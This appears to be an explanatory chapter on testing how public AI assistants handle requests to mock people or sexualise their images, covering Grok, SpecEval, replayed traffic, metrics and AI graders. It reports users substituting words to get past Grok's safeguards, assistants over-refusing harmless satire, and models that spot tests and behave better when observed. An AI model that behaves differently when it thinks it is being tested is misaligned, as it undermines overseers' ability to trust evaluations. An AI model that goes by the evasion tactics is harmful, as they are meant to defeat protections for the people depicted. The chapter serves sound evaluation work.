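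ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every request in the same test. This shows that general-purpose assistants can refuse such requests, but not whether these three would also have refused harmless edits, because Reuters didn't report results for matching harmless requests. Reuters also tested the Grok chatbot after Grok's public account had stopped producing such images in large numbers, so the chatbot's compliance rates can't be used to estimate compliance in public threads.

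Lefkowitz's audit started from 43 incidents. According to Fontana and colleagues, it identified words that users had substituted to get past the safeguards. The incidents can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because they were selected for Grok having produced an image. But they can be used to test how an assistant handles requests that a word filter would miss, as long as nobody publishes the words.

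### Whether models follow their specifications

Controlled tests can also compare a model's behaviour with what its developer promised. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers on specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One AI model wrote 20 prompts for each of 118 statements in the specifications, 2,360 in all. Another AI model judged whether the tested model's answers followed the statements.

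The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a developer's model met the developer's own specification, according to the developer's own judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 84% of the time, GPT-4.1 74% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 64%, though the study's introduction gives 79% for GPT-4.1. Developers have since replaced these models, and the study covered only text and single exchanges. The researchers also deliberately mixed weak and demanding tests, so the scores don't predict how often users would see a violation.

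In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe of OpenAI describe a similar test with 596 prompts. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, while the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The prompts were again text only, and none tried to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because minor and serious failures count equally.

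Because OpenAI's rule on abuse doesn't require the target's consent, a model could publicly insult a professor at his student's request and still get full marks on both tests. An operator that wants to protect targets has to add a consent requirement to its own tests.

Such tests can still reveal an unclear rule. Guo and Wolfe normally give the grader a short note on what counts as compliance for each prompt, but they point out that omitting the note would show how a model interprets the specification unaided. OpenAI could give several models the student's request and the rule on abuse, without a note. If the models split evenly on whether the roast was allowed, the rule would need rewriting.

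### Replaying real traffic

Testers can reuse real prompts instead of writing their own. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders then counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, the researchers counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real use.

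Replaying conversations correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its frequency changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got 7 of 13 right, barely better than chance. But one forecast from the replayed conversations was about 21 times too low, apparently mainly because the test environment didn't match the real one.

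An operator could do the same with public threads by cutting each one off just after the tag and generating the reply without posting it. It would need to oversample conversations with images. The confirmed Delft cases made up only about 75 in every 100,000 conversations, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain seven or eight, compared with about 300 in a random sample of 10,000 image conversations. The operator could then weight the results to match normal traffic.

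Two limits of OpenAI's study matter more for a public assistant. The researchers excluded conversations with attached files, but the worst abuse involves photos. They also generated only one reply per conversation, so they couldn't observe requesters pushing further after the assistant complied. Replayed requests also reflect what the old assistant allowed. If it refused swimwear edits, users will have stopped asking for them, and a more permissive successor would pass the test and then receive those requests after release.

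Outsiders can use public conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Researchers who study public assistants have an advantage because the threads are already public. The threads that Migliarini and colleagues analysed could serve as a first test set for mockery.

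### What to measure

No single score can describe how an assistant handles these requests. An operator could report at least these:

| Metric | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance by type of target | Share of harmful requests fulfilled, separately for private people, creators and politicians | Small groups give unstable figures |
| Over-refusal on satire | Share of harmless twins declined | Bland jokes count as successes |
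| Drift | Compliance when a user asks for an edit in five small steps, minus compliance when the user asks for it at once | A model that always complies shows no drift |
| Consistency | Share of matched requests that get different answers when only gender or party changes | Some answers differ by chance |

Tests make it easier than observation does to break results down by target, because the testers decide who each invented person is. They don't have to guess who is a private individual, which the AI model in the Delft study got wrong almost half the time. But to have a good chance of detecting that compliance has doubled from 2% to 4%, testers would need about 1,100 requests for each type of target, for each version of the assistant.

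A *pair score* combines compliance and over-refusal into one measure, the share of pairs in which the assistant declines the harmful request and fulfils the matching harmless one. An assistant that always refuses or always complies scores zero.

Averages can hide inconsistency. Suppose, in another invented example, that testers write 200 pairs of requests that differ only in the target's gender. The assistant mocks only the man in 12 pairs and only the woman in 10. The rates of mockery for men and women differ by just one percentage point, yet 22 pairs (11%) get unequal treatment. The testers should also send identical requests twice. If 10% of those get different answers, gender probably explains little of the unequal treatment.

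The cleanest way to test whether an assistant treats political parties alike is to use invented politicians with the same voting record and different party labels. Real politicians have done different things, so an assistant may have good reason to write harsher jokes about one of them.

Image results need separate scores for how sexualised the image is and how recognisable the person remains. *BODYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for defences against AI nudification, assesses both without using explicit content. According to the paper, changing someone's face slightly doesn't make the picture proportionately less harmful. Averaging the two scores would wrongly imply a proportionate reduction in harm.

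### Models that recognise tests

An assistant may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it identified 98.9% to 100% of the traditional tests. It labelled about 5% of real conversations as tests, and about the same share of replayed conversations.

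A thread with invented usernames, flawless synthetic faces and one tidy request would be easy to recognise as a test. Testers can keep the typing errors, irrelevant replies and bad photos from the original thread, then ask a separate model whether the result looks real. They can also compare the assistant's refusal rate in the test with its rate in real public threads. If it declines 99% of abusive requests in the test and 80% in real threads, the test is probably too easy or too obviously a test.

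### Graders that misjudge humour

Nobody can read a hundred thousand replies, so testers use AI models to grade them. These graders can apply a rule too literally. OpenAI's specification limited models to general advice in emergencies, and Ahmed and colleagues found that graders failed models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though those instructions could save a life.

Graders can make the same mistake with humour, because a joke's literal wording often differs from its meaning. A literal grader could fail a sweary joke about a senator's budget and pass "What a brave choice of dress" under a stranger's wedding photo. Asking whether a reply is offensive makes this problem worse. Testers will probably get better results by asking narrower questions, such as what the joke is about and whether readers could believe its claim.

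Graders also differ. In *SpecEval*, Gemini 2.0 Flash was relatively lenient and GPT-4.1 relatively harsh, and both slightly preferred their own answers. Guo and Wolfe have their grader score each answer five times and take the median. This reduces random variation but not a bias present in all five scores. They also write sample answers, have people label them, and check that the grader agrees with the labels. For mockery, those samples should include polite cruelty and harmless swearing.

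Image graders can have biases. *BODYBENCH* notes that PickScore, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, tends to favour more sexualised ones. A developer that used such a score to choose the best edit could unknowingly make its assistant more likely to sexualise people.

People don't always agree about jokes. If five annotators split three to two over a limerick, treating the majority view as correct would penalise the assistant for a reasonable choice. It is fairer to leave that item out of the score and keep it for discussion.

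### Test sets that age

People reword their requests when a safeguard blocks them. A test set built from January's bikini requests might have given Grok a good score in March, even though users were getting other sexualised edits.

Comparing one version of an assistant with the next still requires a fixed test set. An operator can keep one set secret and unchanged, and add a second set from recent incidents every few months. It shouldn't combine the two scores, because the newer items will often be harder. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* points out that a company may find more harmful outputs because it has started looking harder. If regulators or journalists treated every rise in the number found as a failure, companies would have a reason to stop updating their tests.
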